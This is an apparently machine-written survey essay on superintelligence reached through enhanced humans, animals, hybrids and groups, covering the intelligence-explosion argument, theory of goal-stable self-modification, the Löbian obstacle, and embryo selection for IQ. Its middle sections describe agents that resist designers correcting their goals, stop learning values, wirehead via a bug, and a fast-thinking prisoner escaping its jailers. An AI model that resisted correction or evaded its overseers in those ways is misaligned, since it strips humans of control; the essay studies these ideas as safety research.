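# Superintelligence by routes other than AI: the safety of enhanced humans, enhanced animals, human-AI hybrids and groups

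## The routes to superintelligence and the question they raise

Superintelligence is a mind or system that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly all fields of thought. Most writing on the subject concerns computer programs, but a superintelligence need not be one. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) defined it as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including social skill and general wisdom. A digital computer or a culture of cortical tissue could satisfy that definition.

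A route to superintelligence can start from a machine, a person, an animal, a hybrid of person and machine, or an organised group. All of these routes involve self-enhancement, in which a mind or group raises its own abilities, possibly many times over. Researchers have asked whether the enhanced mind or group would still care about anybody else, but they have mostly asked this about machines.

### Good's intelligence explosion

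The central argument predates most of the technology. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good wrote that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good defined this as a machine that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that is the subject of most of the later literature on safety.

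In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers turned the passage into an argument with numbered premises. Suppose some system is more intelligent than any human and exceeds its creator's intelligence by a margin δ. Suppose also that it and each of its successors can create a system more intelligent than itself by at least δ, and that nothing stops them from doing so. After enough steps, the series reaches a system as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Chalmers suggests treating δ as a ratio so that the steps cannot become negligible.

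The argument for an intelligence explosion depends almost entirely on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that more intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. This thesis could be false. Chalmers imagines a 10% gain in one generation that leads to 5% in the next and 2.5% in the one after. If the gains keep halving, intelligence levels off about 21% above its starting point, which is too small an improvement to be an explosion.

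Nothing in this reasoning refers to silicon. Chalmers shows that it does not need a single thing called intelligence either. Any capacity will do, if having more of it brings proportionately more ability to create systems that have it. In a 2014 online reading group on Bostrom's work (*SRG 4*), a participant replaced "machine" with "person" throughout Good's paragraph, and the argument kept its structure. Another participant pointed out that a single person, however bright, does not have enough time in one life to master every field at once. Chalmers accepts that enhanced brains could begin an intelligence explosion, but suspects that the speed and architecture of biological tissue would limit it, so that enhancement would be "at best a first stage".

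In the more general version of the argument, an explosion in one capacity increases only the other capacities that correlate with it. Chalmers thinks that skill at calculation may well rise with intelligence, but he is less sure about wisdom. Showing that benevolence would rise too requires a separate argument, and this gap matters for safety.

### Vinge's other paths

In *Technological Singularity* (1993), the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge was among the first to list several routes to superintelligence together. He named four: computers that "wake up", large networks that wake up together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human intellect. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

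Vinge called the approaches that build on people Intelligence Amplification, and he thought they were very likely an easier route to superintelligence than AI. He reasoned that humans already embody solutions to the hardest design problems, so enhancing a person should take less understanding than building a mind from scratch. He proposed teams of humans and computers at chess tournaments, and office networks whose designers would treat the working group as a "combination organism".

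One of Vinge's proposals involved animals. He estimated that a connection to the optic nerve might carry about a megabit per second, but he saw no use in inserting a dense grid of electrodes into a fully developed brain, which has no structures ready to receive it. A grid already in place while the brain was forming might work better, because the brain could grow around it. Vinge therefore suggested experiments on animal embryos, which he expected to fail for years and then perhaps to produce animals with extra senses and "interesting intellectual abilities".

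Vinge had hoped that some of these approaches would be clearly safer than AI, but reported that they were not. He wrote that amplifying individuals "creates a rather sinister elite". He argued that millions of years of evolution have inclined people to treat competition as deadly, and that a creature built from scratch "might possibly be a much more benign entity".

This one-paragraph conjecture combines two separate worries, one about the power of an elite and one about the motives evolution left us. It is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the essay. A mind built from scratch is kinder only if its builders give it kind motives, and Vinge doubted that they could do so reliably. He thought that any rules strict enough to work would make the machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, which competition would favour.

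Chalmers disagrees, arguing that minds that start from humans would probably keep basic human values, whose faults are at least familiar, and that the risks "may be correspondingly smaller". David Pearce (2012), in *The Biointelligence Explosion*, agrees with Vinge about the faults but sees them as a reason to rewrite human nature, including its motives. He describes a heritable readiness to harm outsiders, notes that men killed more than 100 million people in the twentieth century, and concludes that the greatest danger lies in leaving human nature as it is. These positions are all extrapolations from ordinary people or imagined machines, because nobody has yet observed a person enhanced far beyond the normal range.

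### Bostrom's five paths and three forms

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) provided the usual classification of the routes to superintelligence. The verdicts below follow the reading group's summary in *SRG 4* and a set of diagrams from the same year, *A Visualization of Nick Bostrom’s Superintelligence*.

| Path | What it involves | Bostrom's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | Software that people write or train | Can reach full superintelligence; the way there is unclear and may contain jumps |
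| Whole brain emulation | A scan of a particular brain, run as software | Can reach full superintelligence through steady progress in existing techniques |
| Biological cognition | Nutrition, drugs, selection of embryos, removal of harmful mutations | May reach a weak form by itself |
| Brain-computer interfaces | Implants that link a brain to a computer | Unlikely to get there |
| Networks and organisations | Better communication, incentives and pooling of information | Possible in principle; already improving slowly |

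Implants get a low rating because surgery carries serious health risks and the eyes and ears already deliver information at a rate that is hard to beat. The brain is probably limited more by how it processes information than by how fast it receives it. The list does not include a route through enhanced animals.

Bostrom also distinguished three forms that superintelligence might take. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. *From HLAI to Superintelligence* (Chen, 2023) quotes his example of an emulation that runs at ten thousand times the speed of a brain and could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and much cleverer, in the way that humans are cleverer than other animals. Vinge had made a similar distinction when he asked whether a thousand years of dog thought, run at high speed, would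 produce any human insight.

EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* defines a collective superintelligence as many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any existing cognitive system across many general domains. This 2014 definition is looser than Bostrom's position in 1998, when he denied that companies or the scientific community could qualify, partly because nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". It admits groups in principle, but no existing group meets it. Bostrom thought that each form of superintelligence could eventually produce the others, so they differ in what they can do directly. Slowness remains a weakness of the collective form. In her reading group notes *Superintelligence 5* (2014), the researcher Katja Grace observed that when someone steals chewing gum from a large retailer, the company responds no faster than a single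 shop assistant can. Any intelligence the company adds comes from procedures it wrote months earlier.

### Why machines rank first

Bostrom argues that machines have advantages over brains in both hardware and software. Electronic components switch about ten million times faster than neurons and exchange signals about two million times faster, and a designer can connect more of them than would fit in a skull. A programmer can easily edit a digital mind without destroying it and can copy it at will, and the copies share the original's goals. Some of these advantages affect safety as well as power, because the owner of a digital mind can test a change on a copy first, which nobody can do with a person.

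Bostrom also compares how difficult the routes are. In his model, the rate at which intelligence rises equals the effort applied divided by "recalcitrance", the system's resistance to improvement. *Superintelligence 6* (Grace, 2014) sets out his estimates of recalcitrance for several routes. Better diet has steeply diminishing returns. Genetic enhancement should become easier as methods improve and harder again later, and each round has to wait for children to grow up. Organisations are very hard to improve, since vast effort makes the world only a couple of percent more productive each year. Recalcitrance could be low for digital minds, because a project can grow by orders of magnitude just by buying more hardware.

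*Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) collected early objections. The economist Robin Hanson argued that "intelligence" names many separate mental skills with no single place to improve them, so one project could hardly outpace the rest of the world. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suggested that growing complexity might limit the intelligence of both machines and humans, which could be why whales, with larger brains than ours, are not superintelligent. Such a limit would apply to every route to superintelligence. Hanson's objection concerns the concentration of power. If Hanson is right, an intelligence explosion by any route would spread its gains over many parties.

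Events since then have left less time for the slower routes. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, December 2026) counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as solved in six months of 2026, during a wave of AI results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) found that the AI model Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on AI research tasks. These results do not yet amount to superintelligence in the sense above. In *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026), which uses questions that people find easy, the five best models averaged 86% when required to be right consistently.

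A child born from an embryo selected today will turn twenty in about 2047. In spring 2026, superforecasters polled by the Forecasting Research Institute gave 2047 as their median date for AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming such AI arrives this century. Pearce expected gains through inherited genes to take hundreds or even thousands of years, though he thought adults editing their own genes might go faster. So the genetic route probably matters only if AI progress stalls or governments hold it back. The hybrid and group routes don't require such a wait, because people already work with AI systems and in organisations.

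The slower routes could also matter by affecting the machine route. Bostrom wrote in The Conversation that perhaps the most attractive path is to enhance human cognition first, so that a more competent generation would oversee the arrival of machine superintelligence, even though smarter researchers would bring it about sooner.

### One theory or several

A theory of benevolent self-enhancement describes the conditions under which an agent that enhances itself will care about the welfare of others afterwards. The question is whether one theory must cover every route to superintelligence or each route needs its own.

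The case for a single theory is that Good's loop works the same way in a program, a surgeon's patient or a ministry. An earlier version decides what a later, more capable version will be like, and outsiders have to live with the outcome. The case for several theories is that the proposed safeguards depend on particular features of machines. Chalmers describes an ideal in which AI designers can prove that their system and all its successors will keep benign values. He credits it to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, and formal work on self-modification pursues versions of it. Such a proof requires goals that can be written down. No text specifies a person's motives, and a company's charter may be a poor guide to what the company actually pursues. People also have moral status, meaning that their interests count for their own sake, which rules out much of the testing and discarding that engineers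 do with software. The question is how much of the theory still holds without these assumptions about machines.

An answer has to distinguish three dangers. The first is that an agent starts with bad values. A powerful agent is aligned when what it pursues agrees with what the people affected by it value, and it can be misaligned without being hostile. Chalmers gives the example of a system that values scientific progress and is neutral about human existence. He thinks humans could not expect to survive it in the long run. Vinge's worry about evolved aggression is also about starting values.

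An agent's values may also change on the way to superintelligence. Value drift is a change in values that the agent's earlier self would not have endorsed, and goal stability means keeping the same final goals through self-modification. Vinge asked of a mind that had grown for thousands of years, "what fellow-feeling can it have with the soul that it was originally?" Chalmers gives the example of a well-meaning system that builds a powerful successor in an emergency, with no time to get the successor's values right. Goal stability does not help if the original values are bad, since it preserves cruelty as well as kindness. And if Immanuel Kant was right that a fully rational being is also a moral one, a mind ought to revise its values as it grows, and locking them in would be a mistake. Chalmers leans towards David Hume's opposing view, that any degree of intelligence can go with any values,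 but does not claim to be certain.

The remaining danger is power that others cannot check. It can arise even when an agent's values are decent and perfectly stable, because the agent still makes mistakes and the people they harm may have no way to object. Vinge illustrated the danger with a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the jailers and, given years of subjective time, gets out. Hanson has argued that it matters more for AI systems to obey the law than to share human values. Chalmers answers that an agent much stronger than everyone else, with sufficiently different values, has little incentive to obey. Their disagreement depends on how large the gap in ability is and how quickly it opens, which vary a good deal between routes. A gene-edited child spends two decades among parents, teachers and courts before it can outthink them, while the owner of a digital mind could run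 a thousand copies of it in an afternoon.

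## What the theory of safe self-modification says, and which minds it assumes

Most of the theory is about how to build a machine that can rewrite itself and will still care about people afterwards. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), an early example, uses "Friendly AI" for systems that benefit humans and do not harm them from the moment they can make plans in the real world, however far they improve after that. A safeguard therefore cannot depend on the machine having low intelligence or false beliefs, since self-improvement would correct both. Yudkowsky also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could restrain the machine by force, so its safety would have to come from its own goals.

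"Friendly" here describes how the machine behaves, whether or not it has anything like human friendship instincts. Yudkowsky treats selfishness as a product of evolution, and does the same for the self-serving beliefs that arise in social animals who are imperfect at deceiving one another. A mind's designers could leave both out. He considers it absurd to fear that machines will rebel as an oppressed people might.

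On this account an enhanced person starts with a handicap, because they are already selfish. But they can also already recognise unfriendly behaviour, whereas a machine's builders have to supply that knowledge somehow. Yudkowsky discusses sceptics who imagine an AI that sets out to solve a mathematical problem and turns the whole solar system into computing hardware, killing everyone. The story is persuasive because everyone who hears it already knows that this is unfriendly.

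Yudkowsky wanted the machine to be able to change its opinions. He imagines a planet where two parties, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight over which side of the road to drive on, though both ultimately want fewer accidents. A Friendly traffic controller would pick whichever side the facts favour. If it switches sides because of new accident figures, it is still pursuing the same goal with updated beliefs, so this is not value drift. His ideal was a machine that would do the friendly thing even if all its programmers were wrong about what that was. This is hard to combine with strict goal stability, because a machine that can correct mistakes in its makers' philosophy can also introduce new ones.

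### Why an agent protects its goals

The usual argument for goal stability comes from Omohundro's *The basic AI drives* (2008), which argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain tendencies, including a tendency to protect their goals, unless somebody deliberately counteracts them. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) illustrates goal protection with chess. Suppose a machine's goal is to play good chess, and it could swap that goal for another. It judges the swap by its present goal, and a future self that cared about something else would play less chess, so the machine has a reason to refuse.

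The transcript of Omohundro's talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), adds the steps that connect this to self-improvement. A better algorithm benefits the machine for the rest of its existence, and an accidental change of goal does damage for just as long. So the machine should study itself closely before altering anything, and should write its goals down clearly for later versions. Omohundro expects those goals to take the form of a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is. Economists have proved that an agent whose choices fit no such function can lose resources without gaining anything. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will keep driving around the three cities. Markets and natural selection create pressure to fix only the inconsistencies that some rival is exploiting now, while a self-improving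 machine would look for all of them.

Omohundro allows three exceptions. A utility function might refer to its own contents, so that an agent satisfies it by rewriting it. It might take up so much memory that deleting unused parts is worthwhile. And an agent in a conflict might give itself a real desire for revenge and show this to its opponents as a deterrent. He thinks the first two are unlikely in practice. The third seems much more likely, since it could happen wherever several powerful minds face each other, and the agent would be choosing to make itself less benevolent.

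### Which agents rewrite their own goals

Omohundro's argument is informal, and it leaves open what happens to an agent that does not look ahead properly. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked this out mathematically. In their model, the agent chooses an ordinary action at each step and also chooses the utility function it will have at the next step. (In a variant it chooses its next policy, meaning the rule that picks its actions.) The value of an action a after a history h has the form

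Q(h, a) = E[u + γV]

where E is the expected value, u is the utility of what happens next, V is the value of everything later, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts the future. The results depend on which utility function supplies u, and on whether V takes account of the agent's having changed.

| Agent | Utility function that judges the future | Policy it expects to follow later | Attitude to rewriting itself |
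|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The future one | Either | Seeks it |
| Ignorant | The present one | The present one | Indifferent |
| Realistic | The present one | The one it will really have | Avoids harmful changes |

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface. Typing a certain command sets the program's utility to the maximum, whatever happens on the board. A hedonistic agent types the command because its future self will be perfectly satisfied. An ignorant agent predicts that it will go on playing as before either way, so it is indifferent to typing the command and may wreck itself by accident. A realistic agent foresees that its successor would no longer try to win, so it doesn't type the command.

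The main theorem is that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also act optimally by the original utility function. The proof is that, at each step, choosing a successor that would act worse after some observation lowers the agent's expected utility, because the agent gives every observation a nonzero probability. An optimal agent will therefore not choose that successor. The guarantee covers only situations that the agent reaches.

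Everitt and colleagues call the realistic agent's good performance "nearly tautological", and its safety depends mostly on their assumptions. They assume that the agent knows what each modification would do to it, that modifications do not affect its beliefs about the world, that nobody else modifies it, and that its original utility function is a good one. If the utility function is not good, the agent will resist designers who try to fix it. A realistic agent whose designers meant it to learn its values gradually would want to stop learning and keep the values it had at that point.

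### Why a smarter successor is hard to trust

The realistic agent knows what its successor will do, which is a strong assumption when the successor is cleverer. *Embedded Agency* (2019) uses the term "Vingean reflection" for the harder task of trusting a future self to pursue one's goals without predicting its actions in detail. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this task in 2013 for agents that act only on proofs, and ran into a problem called the Löbian obstacle. *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* explains it roughly as follows.

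1. A parent agent will build a child only if it can prove that all the child's actions will be safe.
2. The parent cannot check the actions one by one, because a child whose every move it could foresee would hardly be smarter.
3. It can check the child's design, and confirm that the child acts only after proving that an action is safe.
4. To conclude that the action really is safe, the parent must accept that whatever the child proves is true.
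5. If the child uses the parent's own proof system, the parent is now vouching for itself, and a consistent system cannot do that in general.

The last step follows from a theorem that the mathematician Martin Löb published in 1955. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains that a proof system can trust itself about a statement only if it can already prove that statement. The argument works for any claim, even a false one such as "0 = 1". It uses a sentence L that means "if L is provable, then 0 = 1". If L were provable, the system could also prove that L is provable, and from these two facts it could prove that 0 = 1. A system that trusts its own proofs can therefore prove that if L is provable, then 0 = 1. This is what L says, so the system has proved L, and it follows that 0 = 1.

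A parent can trust a child that uses a weaker proof system, but then each generation is weaker than the last, and the chain of trust ends after finitely many steps. The *Walkthrough* describes constructions that avoid this decline but make the agent somewhat unreasonable. In one of them, an agent that reasons with ordinary arithmetic can trust its successors indefinitely, but it comes to believe that standard set theory contains a contradiction. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, considers the more modest option of letting the second agent prove theorems but not act on them. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean limiting which parts of its code it may rewrite. Letting agents trust their future selves without grounds doesn't work either. *Embedded Agency* notes that such agents may put off a task forever, always expecting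 to do it later.

The obstacle looks less serious than it did in 2013. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that it does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, and sketches some basic positive results for agents that maximise expected utility. Abram Demski wrote in *Seeking Collaborators* that he had lost interest in the logical approach for this reason. He also expected the most accessible new results to cover mainly AI systems whose values are "entirely pinned down". Working systems don't attempt proofs. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, a 2026 machine-learning conference paper by Wang, Piękos and colleagues, describes coding agents that edit their own code and keep the versions with the best benchmark scores. The researchers found that a version's score can be a poor predictor of how well its descendants will do.

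This problem also bears on people, even though they do not reason in formal systems. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that standard logics of knowledge and belief, which game theorists and philosophers use to model rational agents generally, become inconsistent in the same way once those agents can reason about their own reasoning. The paper offers two replacement logics that avoid the problem. People trust their future selves out of habit and because of their record so far. That is reasonable when next year's self will be much like this year's, but the record is weak evidence about a self with twice the intelligence.

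### A worked example

Once proof gives way to probability, an agent has to gamble with its values. Suppose a change would raise what an agent achieves by 10%, but has a 5% chance of reversing its values. Count the agent's present achievement as 1, and suppose that a reversed successor would do harm worth D, both measured by the agent's present values. The change then has an expected value of

0.95 × 1.1 − 0.05 × D = 1.045 − 0.05D

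This is more than 1 only if D is below 0.9, so the agent accepts only if the loss from reversal is less than 90% of what it now achieves. If the successor were 10% more capable and wanted the exact opposite, D would be 1.1 and the agent would refuse. If the successor merely lost interest and achieved nothing, D would be 0 and the agent would accept.

If the agent accepts ten such changes in a row, each with an independent 5% risk, its values survive all ten with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. An agent whose values survive achieves about 2.6 times as much as before, so the expected achievement is 55% higher than at the start, even if any failure reduces achievement to nothing. Each decision was correct by the values the agent held when it made it, yet there is a 40% chance that those values are lost. This doesn't contradict Everitt and colleagues, whose agent knows what each modification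 will do, but it does mean that an agent can protect its goals in Omohundro's sense and still lose them.

The calculation also leaves out the effects on other people. The agent gets the 10%, but the harm from a reversal may fall mostly on others, who would probably set D much higher.

### How people and groups differ from the model

These results assume a single agent with a fixed utility function and access to its own workings. People have very little such access. Everitt and colleagues remark that humans could in principle rewire their own brains but lack the technology and knowledge to make more than crude changes. An emulated person would have the access to edit their own mind, though perhaps not the understanding. There is also no reason to expect a brain to store its abilities and motives separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Human Enhancement* (2015) points out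 that biomedical enhancements involve trade-offs because they act on particular traits. For example, a longer life may bring a longer period of frailty, and greater altruism may make a person worse at surviving. For most proposed enhancements, nobody can say whether the risk to the person's values is 5% or 50%.

People also lack a fixed utility function. Their goals conflict and change with experience. One person may behave like each of Everitt's agents at different times. Someone who takes a drug to feel content whatever happens is acting like the hedonistic agent. Someone who takes a stimulant to get through an exam, without considering how it might alter later choices, is closer to the ignorant agent. The theorem applies to people only to the extent that they resemble the realistic agent, and an enhancement might strengthen or weaken that resemblance.

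This looseness has a benefit, though. The realistic agent resists anyone who tries to correct its goals, but people sometimes let others argue them out of bad values. An enhanced person with slightly wrong values might therefore still be correctable when a perfectly stable machine would not be. I expect unsettled goals to make both good and bad values easier to change.

The assumption of a single agent fails in two ways. First, other people shape everyone's values, and the person who chooses to edit a child's genes is not the person who lives with the change. Second, a group without consistent judgements has no single utility function to protect. Omohundro notes that a system can be irrational as a whole because its parts are each rational but conflict with one another. In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski plans an extension to several stakeholders with different values. Few committees meet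 either of the conditions he identifies in an existing result of this kind, by the researcher Andrew Critch: everyone's beliefs and values are known, and everyone describes the world in the same terms.

### Choosing for a self with different values

Philosophers who write about human choice have mostly started from the fact that preferences change. Blackford (2021), in *Destiny and Desire*, draws on L. A. Paul's book *Transformative Experience* (2014). Paul calls an experience transformative if it gives a person knowledge they could not get any other way and also changes the standards by which they judge it. Having a child is a familiar example. Such experiences are difficult for decision theory because the person has different preferences before and after, and Paul asks, "Which set of preferences should you be most concerned with?"

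The realistic agent would judge a change by its present values. Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) defends a compromise, in which a person decides by a weighted average of the utilities of their past, present and future selves. This seems humane for choosing a career, but it can approve a harmful change in the worked example above. Suppose the reversed successor does harm of 1.1 by the agent's present values and good of 1.1 by its own, on the same scale. An agent that counts only its present values refuses the change. If it gives the successor's values more than about 9% of the weight, the average favours the change, and the agent loses the protection that Omohundro's argument relies on.

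Nicholas Agar accepts moderate enhancement, up to about the best that humans can now do, but thinks people should decline radical enhancement, which would far exceed the intellect of Einstein or the speed of Usain Bolt. He argues that people who fully understood radical enhancement would prefer to stay much as they are, and that people who underwent it might be glad afterwards, but only because it had changed the values they judge by. If he is right about this, we cannot find out whether enhanced people's values have drifted by asking them whether they approve of the result. Agar also holds that humans should judge enhancements by human standards, since an experience that one species properly values may be worth nothing to another.

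Blackford is not persuaded that all humans share a rich set of values, or that such a set would include a wish to remain human. People may well be naturally dissatisfied with their limits. He adds that they make transformative choices all the time, such as joining the army or training as doctors, and that their present values include some openness to having different ones. A change that the earlier self was open to is not value drift as the theory defines it. But he concedes that radical enhancement is a special case. A medical student can look at doctors to see what medicine does to people, but nobody has yet been radically enhanced. He therefore recommends trying moderate enhancement first, with pauses to take stock along the way.

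Pauses help only if the people assessing the changes have not drifted as well, so some of them would have to be unenhanced. A larger gap is that Paul, Pettigrew and Agar mainly ask what a person should choose for their own life, while a theory of benevolent self-enhancement is about the effects on everyone else. Someone can consent to becoming a colder person, but that doesn't protect the people they will be cold to. Blackford comes closest to addressing this when he worries that enhanced and unenhanced people might stop feeling spontaneous empathy for each other, which could end in civil strife.

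### Whether intelligence brings benevolence

Value drift would be much less worrying if minds became kinder as they became more intelligent. Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, consider three ways this might happen. An intelligent agent might find that kindness is in its interest, develop a lasting kindly disposition, or come to value human welfare for its own sake. They conclude that these routes are insufficient or unlikely in a highly intelligent AI system unless somebody designs for them.

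LessWrong's *Benevolence*, an encyclopedia entry that Fox helped to write, explains the reasoning. People cooperate because others can reward them, punish them and spread word of how they behave. This works between agents of roughly equal power, but an agent far more intelligent than those around it has little to gain or fear from them. People sometimes come to value kindness for its own sake, a shift that Immanuel Kant described. According to the entry, a powerful AI is unlikely to make this shift because, as Omohundro argued, replacing one's goals is usually a bad way to achieve them.

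The point about power applies to every route. A person enhanced far beyond everyone else would also stop needing their cooperation. The rest of the argument is weaker for people, because most of them already have some kindly dispositions and aren't so attached to their existing goals that their morals couldn't change. They could also change for the worse, since kindness that depended on needing other people may not last once the need is gone.

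Cannon (2010), in *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?*, replied to a talk in which Fox used the treatment of horses to show how little concern the powerful have for the weak. Cannon pointed to the growing animal rights movement, whose members care about creatures that cannot repay them. He also doubted that a mind unable to adjust its goals would deserve to be called superintelligent, though he agreed with Fox that nobody should count on benevolence to arise on its own. Concern for animals might not entirely favor humans, however. Pearce (2019), in *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?*, thinks it unclear why a benevolent superintelligence would want "omnivorous killer apes" to survive in their present form.

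Moral realists, who hold that there are objective moral facts, reply more directly that a superintelligence should be good at finding them. Bostrom (2006) granted that a superintelligence could surpass humans in moral thinking so far as ethics is a matter of knowledge, but added that its first motives would still come from its designers. In *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, Dung reports some evidence on the realists' side from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who observed that very few great scientists supported the Nazis. This evidence is weak because the Nazi government dismissed Jewish scientists from their posts, and many of those who left therefore had reasons besides moral insight.

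Dung accepts that a superintelligence might know what morality requires, but argues that it would usually have no reason to act on that knowledge. Similarly, someone who wants their football team to win has no reason, given that goal, to start supporting the other side. To answer this, the realist needs a second premise, that sincere moral judgements necessarily motivate whoever makes them. Dung rejects this combined objection too, because even if the premise were true, the motive might be weak enough for other goals to outweigh it.

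Dung's argument assumes a final goal unrelated to morality. A chess machine fits this assumption, but many people want, among other things, to do what is right, so a new moral insight gives them a reason to change. The realist's hope is therefore better founded for an enhanced person who starts with that wish than for a machine with an arbitrary goal, provided the wish survives the enhancement.

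## Choosing and editing genes for higher intelligence

Human intelligence amplification means raising human intelligence well above its present level by any biological or technical means. The genetic methods act before birth. With in vitro fertilisation (IVF), a clinic fertilises eggs outside the body, and the parents can choose among the embryos by predicted intelligence. Companies already sell these predictions. Editing an embryo's DNA to raise its intelligence is still a proposal.

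In the theory of self-modification, the realistic agent judges a change by its own values before accepting it. An embryo has no values yet, so its parents must judge for it, and for intelligence they mostly have to base that judgment on a single number.

### From a score to a choice among siblings

That number is a polygenic score, a prediction of a trait from many genetic variants that each have a small effect. Researchers estimate the effects by comparing the DNA and test results of hundreds of thousands of people. To score an embryo, a laboratory reads the DNA of a few cells, counts the copies of each variant, multiplies each count by the variant's estimated effect and adds up the results. The parents see a ranking and choose which embryo to implant, without anyone altering its DNA.

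The method depends on differences between siblings. Each embryo inherits a random half of each parent's DNA, and the genetic variance among full siblings is about half that in the population. The expected gain over an average embryo is therefore

gain = m × 15 × √(s/2)

where m is the average highest value among n random draws from a standard bell curve, 15 points is the standard deviation of IQ, and s is the share of the variance in IQ that the score explains. For ten embryos m is about 1.54. If the score explains 10% of the variance, the gain is 1.54 × 15 × √0.05, or about 5 points.

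| Embryos | Score explains 5% | Score explains 10% | Score explains 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.8 points | 3.9 points | 5.5 points |
| 10 | 3.6 points | 5.2 points | 7.3 points |
| 100 | 5.9 points | 8.4 points | 11.9 points |
| 1,000 | 7.7 points | 10.9 points | 15.4 points |

Going from ten embryos to a thousand only about doubles the gain. A score that explains four times as much variance also doubles it.

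Real gains are smaller, partly because couples rarely have ten embryos to choose from. *Screening human embryos for polygenic traits has limited utility* (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019) reports that an IVF cycle typically gives three to eight viable embryos, with a median of five. It also reports that 35% of embryos have the wrong number of chromosomes when the mother is 35, and 60% when she is 40. The embryo with the best score may also fail to implant. Parents who select for lower risk of heart disease as well as higher IQ will gain less on each than if they selected for it alone.

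Scores also tend to predict less well within a family than across a population. Suppose a variant is common among families that can afford good schools. Its carriers will do better on tests because of their schooling, so the score will count the variant as a sign of higher intelligence. But two siblings grow up in the same home and go to similar schools, so the variant won't help predict which of them will do better. The s in the formula should therefore come from comparisons between siblings, but companies have often advertised figures from comparisons between strangers. *Nucleus Genomics faces criticism as it and other firms promise embryo optimization* (2025) quotes the view that headline results without a test within families "will be large overestimates".

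### The forecasts of 2014

In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection alone to have "significant (but likely not drastic) impacts" over the next fifty years. A blog post on their work, *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), gives their main estimate, which is that the best of ten embryos would average 11.5 IQ points more than one picked at random. They assumed that the predictable part of IQ has a standard deviation of 7.5 points among siblings, which in the formula above corresponds to a score that explains half of the total variance in IQ.

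No such score existed. Oxley (2024) reports that early scores explained less than 1% of the variance in intelligence, and that the best one published in 2018 explained 4.8%. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis based on the methods of 2016 and 2017, estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos would add at most 9 IQ points, assuming a score would eventually capture everything that common variants can explain.

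A small gain in average IQ can still produce many more people with very high IQs. If a whole generation averaged 5 points more, with the same spread, the share of people above 145 would nearly triple, from 0.13% to 0.38%, though none of them would be a superintelligence.

Shulman and Bostrom expected much larger changes from combining selection with eggs and sperm grown from stem cells. Shulman had first described the procedure, iterated embryo selection, in 2009. It has four steps:

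1. Read the DNA of a number of embryos and pick those with the best scores.
2. Take stem cells from them and turn these into sperm and eggs, which would take six months or less.
3. Combine the sperm and eggs to make new embryos.
4. Repeat until the changes are as large as desired.

At 5 points a cycle, ten cycles would add 50 points in about five years. The real gain would be smaller, because selection would use up the useful variation. According to *Iterated embryo selection*, the procedure could in theory raise heritable traits by several standard deviations, and might therefore be a path to superintelligence. Shulman and Bostrom noted that, to avoid inbreeding, a laboratory would need many donors or would have to spend much of its selection on removing harmful variants. The drawback of using many donors is that parents would be less closely related to the children they raised.

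### A test on families that already existed

Karavani and colleagues tested the method with the scores available in 2019. They simulated embryos because they could not wait for real ones to grow up. They randomly paired the genomes of 919 young Greek air force recruits, as if the recruits were couples, and generated ten artificial offspring for each of 500 pairs. The embryo with the highest score had a predicted IQ about 3 points above its siblings' average. With five embryos, the gain was about 2.5 points.

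They also studied 28 large families whose children had already grown up, and asked what would have happened if the parents had chosen among them as embryos by a genetic score for height. The average gain matched the theory, but individual results varied widely. The child with the highest score was the tallest in only 7 of the 28 families, and in 5 families that child was shorter than the siblings' average.

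Each child's IQ would remain uncertain even with much better scores. Karavani and colleagues calculated that if a score explained 30% of the variance in IQ and parents picked the best of ten embryos, the child's IQ would average 109, with a 95% range from 84 to 134. About a quarter of such children would fall below the population average. The method therefore slightly improves the odds for one couple, but its effect is reliable only across many couples.

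### What the scores predict now

Polygenic scores have improved a good deal since 2019. King's College London's *What do polygenic scores really predict* reports that they now explain up to 18% of the differences between people in cognitive and educational outcomes. Family-level effects are strongest for these traits (Lin and colleagues, 2025), so the scores explain less of the difference between siblings.

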